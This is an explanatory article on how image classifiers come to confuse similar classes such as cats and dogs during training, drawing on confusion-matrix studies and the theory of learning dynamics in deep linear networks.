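# Why image classifiers confuse similar classes early in training, and what saliency maps show about it

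## How an image classifier scores classes and how its mistakes are counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, car or truck. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixel values into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, and training gradually corrects them using photographs with known labels. Partway through training, a typical network can tell animals from vehicles but still mixes up cats and dogs.

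Suppose a network at that stage labels a photograph of a cat "dog". To find out why, an engineer draws two heatmaps, one for the cat score and one for the dog score. Each heatmap marks the image regions that a method credits with influence on that score, and both highlight the animal's face. Real heatmaps show the same pattern. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, the head was the bright region for both a breed of dog and a hen. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge drew ordinary heatmaps for the two bird species that a trained network rated most probable. The two heatmaps were nearly the same, differing mostly in intensity.

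The example raises two questions. Why did the network mistake the cat for a dog rather than, say, a truck, and what does the pair of heatmaps prove about the cause? The heatmaps alone do not prove that the network relied on the face and confused the two animals because their faces are similar. The reason lies in how a network computes its scores.

### From pixels to class scores

The classic design for images is the convolutional network. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. On a colour photograph, a filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026, lecture notes written by an AI model at Birchfield's prompting). The filter slides across the image. At every position, it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. This sum, called the activation, is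 high where the part of the image under the filter resembles the filter's pattern.

A channel is one filter together with its activation at each image position. Each layer has many channels. The next layer's filters take these channels as input instead of raw pixels, so later channels can respond to combinations such as two dark circles above a nose. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the grid of activations, often by keeping only the largest one in each small window.

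Training, not a human designer, turns the filters into feature detectors, as Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues put it in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). A feature is any property of the image that the network has learned to detect, such as red colour, fur or an eye. Real channels seldom match a single word, but this simplification doesn't affect the arithmetic.

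The last step produces the class scores, also known as logits. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, it first adds up each channel's activations over all positions. The result, F(k), measures how much of feature k the picture contains, wherever it may be. The score of class c is then a weighted sum:

S(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) × F(k)

Here w(c,k) is the weight that connects feature k to class c. A feature with a positive weight counts in favour of the class, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each class's score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference to their results.

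A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels. It lets information pass between any two patches, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Its final layer usually computes class scores as a convolutional network's does, as weighted sums of features.

Scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

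P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σⱼ exp(S(j))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and it becomes the network's answer.

### How training changes the weights

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. The common choice for classification is cross-entropy, which *A machine learning approach for image classification in synthetic aperture RADAR* (2025) also uses. For a single image, it equals −log P(true class). If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

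Calculus then gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. For the weights of the final layer the rule is short. Each w(c,k) changes by a small multiple of

[y(c) − P(c)] × F(k)

where y(c) is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Take a cat photograph that the network rates 40% cat and 60% dog. Every feature active in the picture, fur included, gains weight for cat and loses the same amount for dog. A dog photograph with the opposite error pushes the fur weights back again. Over many photographs of both animals, the pushes on fur roughly cancel, while a feature that is stronger in one animal than in the other builds up a lasting difference in weight.

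In practice, the training procedure averages the corrections over a batch of images and updates the weights once per batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the number of updates in it varies a good deal with batch size. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 500 training images for each of 100 classes, or 50,000 in all. On a set of that size, the batches of 128 used in *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) give 391 updates per epoch, while the batches of 1,024 used for one of the networks in *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) give 49.

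That second network's accuracy was 3% after its first epoch, 55% after the 26th and 70% after the 71st, which was the last. It had made roughly 1,270 updates by the end of its 26th epoch. A run with batches of 128 reaches that many updates during its fourth epoch, so an epoch number alone is a poor measure of how early in training a network is.

### What decides between two classes

An error such as dog for cat depends on which of two scores is larger. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives the central formula for everything that follows:

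S(a) − S(b) = Σₖ [w(a,k) − w(b,k)] × F(k)

A feature with equal weights for a and b doesn't affect the difference between their scores, however strongly it is active. The example below uses invented numbers for the misread cat.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Adds to cat score | Adds to dog score | Adds to cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
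| Eyes | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long muzzle | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 8.5 | 9 | −0.5 |

Dog scores half a point higher than the runner-up. In softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores: P(a)/P(b) = exp(S(a) − S(b)). Dog therefore has a probability of 62% when only these two classes are considered. Eriksson and colleagues used this two-class probability to test which image regions make a network favor one of its top two candidates over the other.

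Fur and eyes add 8.5 points to each score, so they don't affect which class the classifier chooses. They are shared features, meaning that they raise the scores of two or more classes by similar amounts. Ears and muzzle are distinguishing features, which raise the score of one class relative to the class it is confused with. The error in this example occurs because the muzzle detector responds too strongly to a cat, as a half-trained detector easily might.

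Whether a feature is shared or distinguishing depends on which classes are being compared. Cats and dogs share fur, but fur distinguishes either of them from a truck, whose weight for fur would probably be negative. This largely explains why the classifier mistook the cat for a dog and not a truck. Several large terms in the score difference between cat and truck favor cat, and one faulty detector cannot outweigh them. When the classifier compares cat with dog, the large terms cancel and the result depends on a few small ones. Some classes rarely have this problem because they have features of their own. Alsallakh and colleagues name zebras and strawberries as examples of classes with such features.

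The formula also shows why the two heatmaps are weak evidence about what caused the error. A heatmap for the dog score can correctly mark the eyes, which contributed 4.5 points to that score, without showing why the dog score was higher than the cat score. The location of the bright area does not help much either, because the ears and muzzle are also part of the head. A bright face could accompany an error caused by shared features, distinguishing features, or both.

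The cancellation is exact for the features that enter the final layer, but a region of the image affects many features at once. Painting over the cat's eyes might also weaken the muzzle detector, which would change the difference between the scores. A feature's weights for the two classes are also rarely exactly equal, so "shared" is a matter of degree.

### Counting the mistakes

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a classifier predicts each class for images of each true class. Birchfield's notes contain a small example from a network that sorted photographs into four classes. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. The network trained on 400 images each of cats, dogs and cars, but only 90 of trucks. The test set had 150 images of each class.

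| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 68 | 20 | 2 |
| Dog | 47 | 95 | 7 | 1 |
| Car | 9 | 5 | 134 | 2 |
| Truck | 21 | 13 | 103 | 13 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix and make up 50.3% of the total. The classifier labeled more cats as dogs than as cats. It made errors in both directions between those two classes, 68 in one and 47 in the other. Between trucks and cars, almost all the errors were in one direction, with 103 trucks labeled as cars and only two cars labeled as trucks.

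Birchfield attributes the cat–dog errors to the animals' similar appearance and the truck errors to the shortage of trucks in training. The truck explanation is plausible but untested, because the notes leave retraining with 400 trucks as an exercise. Two other papers support the explanation for cats and dogs. The classifier in *E-PixelHop* (2021) had 5,000 training images of each animal and still labelled 15.3% of cats as dogs and 19.9% of dogs as cats, but only 2.3% of cats as trucks. Cats and dogs were also the most frequent mix-up in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), at 9% and 9.8%. They remained so when the network was trained on images with permuted pixels, which broke up the local patterns that filters normally detect and cut accuracy from 89% to 57%.

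A classifier can mistake one class for another more often than the reverse for at least two reasons, one of which is how often each class appears in training. A class with few training images produces few updates in its favour, so when an image mostly shows features that both classes share, such as wheels, windows and metal, the classifier picks the common class. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that names emotions in videos. The model mistook rare emotions for common ones but hardly ever the reverse, even though the test set held 45 videos of every class. It confused pairs of common emotions with similar meanings about equally in both directions.

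The other reason is what else appears in the photographs. Fröhlich and colleagues found that a network misclassified flatfish as men but not men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding up the catch, so they activate the network's features for a person. The pictures of men contain no fish that would cause the opposite error.

One-way errors seem characteristic of networks. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared people and networks on the same 16-class task with distorted photographs. For each pair of classes, they subtracted the rate of confusion in one direction from the rate in the other. People showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%, but the average imbalance in those pairs was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. On the same scale, the imbalance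 is 0.14 for Birchfield's cats and dogs and 0.67 for the trucks and cars. Researchers often average the two directions before analysis, which would make the truck errors look like ordinary mutual confusion.

### Looking alike and meaning alike

Classes can be similar visually or semantically. Visually similar classes have pictures with similar colours, textures, shapes or backgrounds. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, which researchers usually measure by how close two words sit in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) gives examples of classes that are similar in one way but not the other. An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look quite different. A deer and a forest are far apart in meaning, but their photographs look similar because deer stand among trees.

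Across all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, Brust and Denzler found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between semantic and visual similarity, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. They also compared each with the confusions of five trained networks, averaging mistakes of one class for the other in both directions. Confusion correlated at 0.39 with semantic similarity and at 0.21 with visual similarity.

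The networks trained on pixels and labels and had no access to WordNet, so the result does not show that they err by meaning more than by looks. Brust and Denzler attribute the higher figure to the network's capacity for abstraction. A simple reading is that animals close together in WordNet tend to share fur, muzzles and four legs, which a trained network detects and a pixel-by-pixel comparison does not. The visual measures in the second comparison were also crude, mostly pixel-by-pixel differences and a rough description of the scene, and the study's visual measures agreed poorly among themselves (0.17 on average, against 0.89 for the semantic ones).

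Filus and colleagues measured the similarity of classes more directly, by treating each class's final-layer weights as a template of the class and comparing the templates. By the score-difference formula, two classes with nearly the same template share most of their features, and a small disturbance can swap them. Many of the closest pairs were also close in meaning, but others were not. One network had similar templates for the toucan and the green mamba (a snake), and another for the bolete (a mushroom) and the coral reef. After looking at sample images, Filus and colleagues suggested that the first pair share green markings and a habitat, and that the second pair both grow in clusters. These explanations are guesses from a handful of pictures. The pairs are still informative in a way that cat and dog are not. Cats and dogs are close in both looks and meaning, so we can't tell which kind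 of closeness caused an error between them.

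## Which classes are confused as training proceeds

A confusion matrix describes a network at one moment. To see how confusions change during training, researchers save copies of the network at intervals, run each copy on the same photographs and compare the matrices. At the very start, the network mislabels many pictures as one of a handful of classes that have little in common with them. The long middle of training fits the usual summary, which is that a network separates broad kinds of things first and then spends most of its training learning to tell similar classes apart. Near the end, many errors involve odd pictures or doubtful labels.

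### Two large blocks of errors

In an early study, Alsallakh and colleagues examined publicly available networks already trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. They reordered the rows and columns of the networks' confusion matrices so that similar classes were next to each other. More than 98% of the errors then fell inside two blocks, one of natural objects such as animals and plants, and the other of artefacts such as vehicles and devices. About half of the classes are artefacts, so errors scattered at random would fall inside the blocks only about half the time.

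They also trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and drew its confusion matrix after the first, second and last epochs. The two blocks were already visible after the first epoch. By the second, they had separated further and subgroups had appeared inside them. By the last epoch, most errors stayed within narrow groups. For example, AlexNet could tell dogs from everything else but often mistook one breed for another.

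Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured how much earlier a network learns broad distinctions than fine ones. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 200 epochs, using only the 1,000 class labels. They scored each answer on whether it matched the exact class and on whether it fell in the right one of three groups: 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 other classes. Group accuracy reached 95% of its final value in 6 epochs. Because a large group is easy to hit by chance, they repeated the scoring with random classes in three groups of the same sizes. Accuracy on these random groups took 64 epochs to reach 95% of its final value.

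The head start was smaller for narrow groups. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach 95% of final accuracy on the animal pictures alone. Its last column shows how many times as long the random groups took.

| Number of animal groups | Groups from WordNet | Random groups of the same sizes | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
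| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

At the end of training, the network named the exact class for 79% of pictures and the right one of the three large groups for 97.7%. So about 89% of its wrong answers were in the right group, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The figure for AlexNet's successors is higher, at 98%, perhaps because Alsallakh and colleagues used two blocks instead of three and arranged the classes to bring out the blocks.

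### The first errors fall on a few classes

Fröhlich and colleagues examined an earlier stage of training, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They turned its confusion matrices into diagrams with a point for each class and an arrow from the true class to the predicted one, thicker for more frequent errors. After one epoch, the network classified 3.14% of pictures correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Many of the thickest arrows led to three classes: computer keyboard, sea and possum. They call such classes hubs. If the network labels a cat "possum" at this stage, this is poor evidence that it has detected anything cats and possums share, because it also labels many other things "possum".

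Filus and Żarski independently reported the same pattern in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025, revised 2026). They trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes and is similar in size to CIFAR-100. The early confusion matrices had vertical stripes. Each stripe is a column filled from top to bottom, which means the network predicts the same class for images of every class.

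Hubs may begin with a network's random initial weights. Alsallakh and colleagues describe the confusion matrix of an untrained network as uniform, but Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, show that this depends on the network's design. They ran the cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10 through small untrained networks with many different sets of random weights. Networks of one design, which kept the average activation in each pooling window, mostly split the pictures evenly. Another design set negative activations to zero and kept the largest value in each pooling window, both very common choices. Networks of that design usually put nearly all the pictures into one class. Which class it was depended on the random weights, so the answers would still look even when averaged over many networks.

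Training has to remove an initial bias toward one class before accuracy can rise far. With two equally common classes, a network that gives the same answer for every picture is right half the time. In further experiments by Francazi and colleagues, stronger initial biases took longer to disappear.

The initial weights only partly explain which classes become hubs. When Fröhlich and colleagues retrained their network from the same weights but showed it the photographs in a different order, keyboard remained a hub, but road replaced sea and bear replaced possum. What networks learn first may also play a part. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks begin by matching the overall frequency of the labels, regardless of the picture. Because all CIFAR-100 classes are equally common, this would make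 the 100 scores nearly equal, so a slightly higher score for one class would be enough for the network to assign it a great many pictures.

The replacements in the second run suggest that the network may have already sorted the pictures into a few rough kinds and was using one class name for each. Sea and road are both outdoor scenes, and possum and bear are both furry animals. Nobody has tested this idea, but another measurement fits it. Fröhlich and colleagues calculated how strongly errors stayed within the natural classes or within the man-made ones, on a scale where zero means no preference. The value was already fairly high after the first epoch, although they attribute part of it to the unequal sizes of the two groups. For random groups of the same sizes, it stayed slightly below zero. Early errors therefore carry some information about broad kinds but very little about which individual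 classes look alike.

### What happens within one epoch

After one epoch, AlexNet's errors formed blocks and ResNet-50's fell on hubs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the epochs differed in length. ResNet-50's epoch was only 49 weight updates, with batches of 1,024. An epoch of ImageNet is about 1,200 updates at that batch size and about 9,400 with batches of 128, so AlexNet could have passed through a hub stage long before its first confusion matrix was recorded.

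However, the runs do not all line up by number of updates, so the table below orders them by the number of images shown, counting repeats. The Mini-ImageNet figures are approximate, and the AlexNet range covers the two batch sizes just mentioned.

| Network and dataset | Epoch | Images shown | Weight updates | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 50,000 | 49 | A few hub classes |
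| Small transformer, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 50,000 | 780 | A few hub classes |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 5 | 250,000 | 2,000–2,600 | Stripes and scatter |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1 | 1.2 million | 1,200–9,400 | Two large blocks |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 25 | 1.25 million | 9,800–13,000 | Groups of similar classes |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 26 | 1.3 million | 1,270 | Groups of similar classes |

ResNet-18 still made scattered errors after 2,000 updates, while ResNet-50's errors were already between similar classes after 1,270. Each ResNet-50 update used about ten times as many images, which may be why the runs are easier to order by number of images than by number of updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also matters. Filus and Żarski raised it gradually over the first ten epochs, so their earliest updates were small. Six measurements from such different runs cannot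 establish a general rule, and the groups may have formed well before the epochs at which the researchers drew their matrices. The table does show that models can be at quite different stages of learning after the first epoch.

### From broad groups to narrow ones

Filus and Żarski tracked the networks' weights as well as their errors. They used the class templates described earlier, in which the final-layer weights of a class stand for the class as a whole, and measured how similar each template was to its closest neighbours. They distinguish three phases:

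- **Initial surge:** The templates of similar classes quickly become more alike. This similarity peaked at about the 15th epoch in convolutional networks and the 40th in transformers.
- **Refinement:** The templates of similar classes move apart again.
- **Stabilisation:** The similarities between templates barely change, while the network continues to remove errors.

During the surge, the classifier should confuse similar classes because their templates are nearly the same. Their weights diverge during refinement, which gives the features that distinguish them more influence.

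The errors changed more slowly than the templates. After five epochs, ResNet-18's templates already formed one block of animals and one of artefacts, while its confusion matrix still showed stripes and scatter. Similar blocks of errors appeared after about 25 epochs. The templates' agreement with WordNet also grew most in roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy grew most over the first 50 to 100. Filus and Żarski conclude that the later gains come mainly from separating neighbouring classes.

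The diagrams of Fröhlich and colleagues show a similar progression. At the 26th epoch, with accuracy at 54.95%, people, trees, animals and objects formed recognisable groups, but there were still many errors between classes in different groups. By the 71st epoch, with accuracy at 70.26%, there were more groups and fewer errors between them.

How clear this progression looks depends on how researchers group the classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 official groups of five classes each, which matched the errors of Fröhlich's network only weakly. Mammals are split among several groups, such as small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores, so some confusions between two furry animals count as errors between groups. Malashin and colleagues found that networks learned broad distinctions ahead of fine ones by a smaller margin on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. They attribute this to the small size of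 the official groups and the vague borders between some of them, such as "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2".

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers go through the same sequence, but more slowly. After five epochs, ResNet-18's templates showed a clear division between animals and artefacts, while those of SwinV2, a transformer, showed only a faint one. By the 200th epoch, the two networks' templates had almost the same structure. A hybrid of the two designs developed its structure sooner than the pure transformers. Later in training, the transformers' templates agreed with WordNet somewhat better, and more steadily, than those of the other networks.

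These differences may come partly from the training procedure rather than the architecture. Filus and Żarski trained the transformers, but not the convolutional networks, with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. They also adjusted the learning rate for each network.

By the end of training, the two types of network made a similar share of their errors within the correct large group. Malashin and colleagues report accuracies for four networks on ImageNet, including one transformer, ViT-B/16, that allow the same calculation as for ResNet-50 above. In all four, 88% or 89% of the wrong answers belonged to the correct one of the three large groups, while exact-class accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 79%.

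Fröhlich and colleagues did find a difference inside the networks when they tested how well a simple classifier could separate the classes using the features of a single layer. In ResNet-50, the classifier's accuracy rose during training and then levelled off. In the early layers of their transformer, it rose and then fell, and the same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers. They suggest the cause is how transformers combine local and distant parts of an image, but they did not test this.

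### The errors that remain

Late in training, wrong answers become slightly less similar to the right ones. Filus and Żarski ranked all classes by their similarity to the true class and scored each wrong answer by its rank, from 0 for the least similar class to 1 for the most similar. When they measured similarity with WordNet, the average score rose early in training, then fell slightly to about 0.75. Random answers would average about 0.5.

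Filus and Żarski suspected that the network already classified ordinary pictures correctly and that its remaining errors were on unusual ones. They tested this by comparing the test pictures that MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, misclassified with the average features of each class. Later in training, the misclassified pictures were further from the average of their true class.

They also inspected examples from three epochs:

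- **Epoch 5:** The network misread clear, typical pictures. It called a missile a dalmatian, though it also confused two breeds of dog.
- **Epoch 50:** The errors involved similar breeds of dog, or parallel bars and a horizontal bar. In one picture both the label and the network's answer were correct, because both objects were present. In another, an ordinary frying pan had the label "wok".
- **Epoch 299:** The network failed on a dog inside a plastic box, a blurred dog and a tiny ant on a large, colourful flower. Other errors again came from wrong labels or from several objects in one picture.

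Five pictures per epoch illustrate the change but are too few to show how common each kind of error is. Larger reviews of ImageNet confirm that doubtful labels are widespread. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an earlier relabelling of 20,000 validation pictures found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of them. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters reviewed predictions that the official labels counted as mistakes and judged some correct and others undecidable, often because they could not tell the fine-grained classes apart. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) also separates errors caused by overlapping classes or several objects in one picture from plain failures of the model.

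These reviews looked at trained networks, so they do not show directly that doubtful labels account for a larger share of errors as training goes on, but simple arithmetic suggests it. If 5 pictures in 100 have a wrong label and the network is marked wrong on all 5, they make up a ninth of its errors when it has 45 errors in total, and a quarter when it has 20.

### Confusions that people share

Fröhlich's fully trained network still often confused the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby with one another. To find out how much of this confusion came from the labels, Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to sort the validation pictures of these classes. Each person completed five questionnaires of 100 questions, in which about a third of the pictures were repeats.

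The participants made fewer errors than the network but had similar difficulties, especially with boys, girls and babies. When they saw a picture again, they gave it a different label 17% of the time. Careless clicks explain little of this, since participants identified at most two per 100 pictures. Between the first and second viewings, the share of participants who chose the official label rose from 42% to 61% for one picture of a boy and fell from 39% to 23% for one picture of a girl. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and no clear age separates a baby from a boy or a girl from a woman.

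Human errors can come from a lack of expertise rather than a problem with the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that people and a ResNet-50 made broadly similar confusions across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but that people did particularly badly on fine-grained ones. Someone who confuses two breeds of terrier may not know the breeds. Telling a boy from a girl requires no such expertise, so the 31-person study is better evidence of ambiguous pictures and labels.

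The network mistook women for girls and girls for women, whereas people often mistook girls for women but much less often made the opposite mistake. Fröhlich and colleagues note that many of the pictures of women show them in bikinis, so the network may have learned to treat a fully clothed woman as a girl. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the confusion comes partly from an ambiguous border between the classes, which no classifier could fully resolve, and partly from a misleading feature that better training pictures could remove.

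### What a record of errors leaves open

The number of confusions depends on the test pictures as well as on the network. *ConfusionFlow* (2019), which describes a tool for plotting confusions over time, reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The network confused cars and trucks about twice as often on a newer set of test pictures as on the original set. This gap appeared in every epoch, while other pairs of classes were confused at similar rates on both sets. The same copy of the network produced both counts, so the difference must come from the pictures.

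A confusion matrix also cannot identify the features behind an error. Fröhlich's network often classified maples as oaks, possibly because of the colour of the leaves, their texture, the outline of the tree or the background. Any of these would produce the same number in the same cell, so Fröhlich and colleagues had to recolour the leaves to investigate.

The order in which confusions disappear fits several causes equally well. Networks might separate broad groups first because the groups differ in coarse visual detail, which networks could pick up sooner than fine detail. Malashin and colleagues tested this and found that early group accuracy depended on fine detail as much as exact-class accuracy did. Alternatively, a network's early layers, which settle first, might be enough to separate broad groups. Alsallakh and colleagues found support for this in AlexNet, whose early layers separated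 such groups almost as well as its output did. In ResNet-50, however, Malashin and colleagues found that the later layers were always clearly better, even for broad groups. Yet both networks produced the same large blocks of errors early in training.

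## Why broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

Theorists study why networks learn broad distinctions first by using models simple enough to solve mathematically. In one such model, a network learns a distinction faster when that distinction accounts for more of the variation in the training data, and broad distinctions usually account for more than fine ones. Experiments on real classifiers support parts of this explanation, though most measure overall accuracy rather than which classes are confused.

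### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed deep linear networks. Such a network has at least two layers of weights, but it lacks the operations between layers, such as setting negative activations to zero, that let an ordinary network compute more than weighted sums. With two layers, its output is

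ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the list of input values, and W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights (matrices) of the two layers. A single layer with the weights W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. It does change how the network learns.

Training reduces the squared difference between the output ŷ and the correct output y. If each update is tiny, the weights hardly change while the network sees the whole training set, so only averages over the set matter. The most important average is C, a table of how strongly each input value goes with each output value. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the input values are equally strong and uncorrelated with one another. The weights then change according to

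τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t is time in epochs, τ is a constant that is smaller at higher learning rates, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Learning ends when W₂W₁ equals C.

These equations are hard to solve directly because every weight affects many others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits C into separate parts called modes:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

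Each mode represents one independent distinction among the training items. It links a pattern across the inputs, v, to a pattern across the outputs, u, with a strength s. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode has a v that is positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants, and a u that is positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

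In earlier work, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had shown that the modes don't interact if the initial weights line up with them. Two numbers then describe each mode: its strength a in the first layer and its strength b in the second. They obey

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each layer changes at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so if both start near zero, both start slowly. Small random initial weights make a and b roughly equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network, m = ab, then follows

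τ dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

The factor m keeps growth slow at first, and the factor s − m slows it again near the end. In between, the mode rises quickly. The result is an S-shaped learning curve:

m(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀)

where m₀ is the starting strength. Suppose a mode starts at a tiny strength ε and counts as learned once it is within ε of its final value s. The formula then gives a learning time of about

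t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Smaller initial weights lengthen the delay before each rise more than the rise itself, which makes the stages of learning more distinct.

In a shallow linear network, which has one layer of weights, each mode instead follows τ dm/dt = s − m. Starting from zero, its strength is m(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), which has no slow start or sudden rise and comes within ε of s after a time τ ln(s/ε). This time depends only logarithmically on s, so the network learns all its modes at nearly the same time.

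### Why broad distinctions tend to be strong

Saxe and colleagues used a family tree to generate artificial data. Each property starts at the root and passes down the branches, with a small chance of changing on each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor share most of their properties. The modes of these data corresponded to the splits in the tree, and broader distinctions had larger values of s. Intuitively, every animal and every plant contributes to the animal–plant mode, whereas only a few items contribute to a mode that separates two kinds of bird.

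However, the order of learning depends on how strong each distinction is, and breadth is only one source of strength. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, were extremely different from each other. These distinctions were then the strongest and had the advantage in learning. The theory therefore doesn't imply that networks learn broad categories first in every dataset.

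### An illustration with four classes

The canary network's inputs only identified each item, and the family structure was in the outputs, because animals share properties. An image classifier's labels have no such structure, since "cat" is as different from "dog" as it is from "truck". If the pictures of different classes were also completely unrelated, all modes would be equally strong and the network would learn them together. Any order in what the classifier learns therefore has to come from similarities among the pictures.

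Such similarities violate the assumption of uncorrelated inputs. Rubruck and colleagues and Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, both give a more general solution. It works when the input correlations have the same input patterns v as C. If a mode has strength d in the input correlations, the deep network follows

τ dm/dt = 2m(s − dm)

The final value becomes s/d, but s still sets the pace. In a shallow network, d sets the pace instead.

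The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose each of four classes has a single typical picture, or prototype, and we measure the similarity of two prototypes by multiplying their corresponding input values and adding up the products.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Truck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

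Each mode corresponds to a pattern that this table, used as a matrix, multiplies by a constant, the pattern's eigenvalue. For the animal–vehicle pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the cat row gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. For the cat–dog pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), it gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With four equally common classes and one output per class, a mode with eigenvalue λ has s = √λ/4 and d = λ/4. Learning time is therefore proportional to 1/√λ in the deep network, apart from the logarithm, and to 1/λ in the shallow one. The table below sets the time for the animal–vehicle distinction to 1.

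| Mode | Pattern (cat, dog, car, truck) | Eigenvalue | Time, deep network | Time, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Animal or vehicle | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat or dog | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Car or truck | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7 |

For an image of a cat, the all-alike mode raises each of the network's four outputs (cat, dog, car, truck) to 0.25. The animal–vehicle mode adds 0.25 to cat and dog and subtracts 0.25 from car and truck, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Finally, the cat–dog mode moves dog's 0.5 to cat, giving (1, 0, 0, 0).

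So the dog output for a cat rises to 0.5 before it falls to 0, even though no cat picture was labeled "dog". Saxe and colleagues found the same kind of error in the canary network, where a salmon's score for "can fly" rose temporarily. They compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. The quickest way to reduce the total error can temporarily increase the error on a particular item.

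They also proved that shallow networks never make these temporary errors, but the proof assumes uncorrelated inputs. In the four-class example, the shallow network does make them, because it learns its modes at different speeds. So when the pictures themselves fall into similar groups, a network doesn't need depth to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Here, depth makes each mode rise suddenly and reduces the cat–dog delay from 7 times to 2.6 times.

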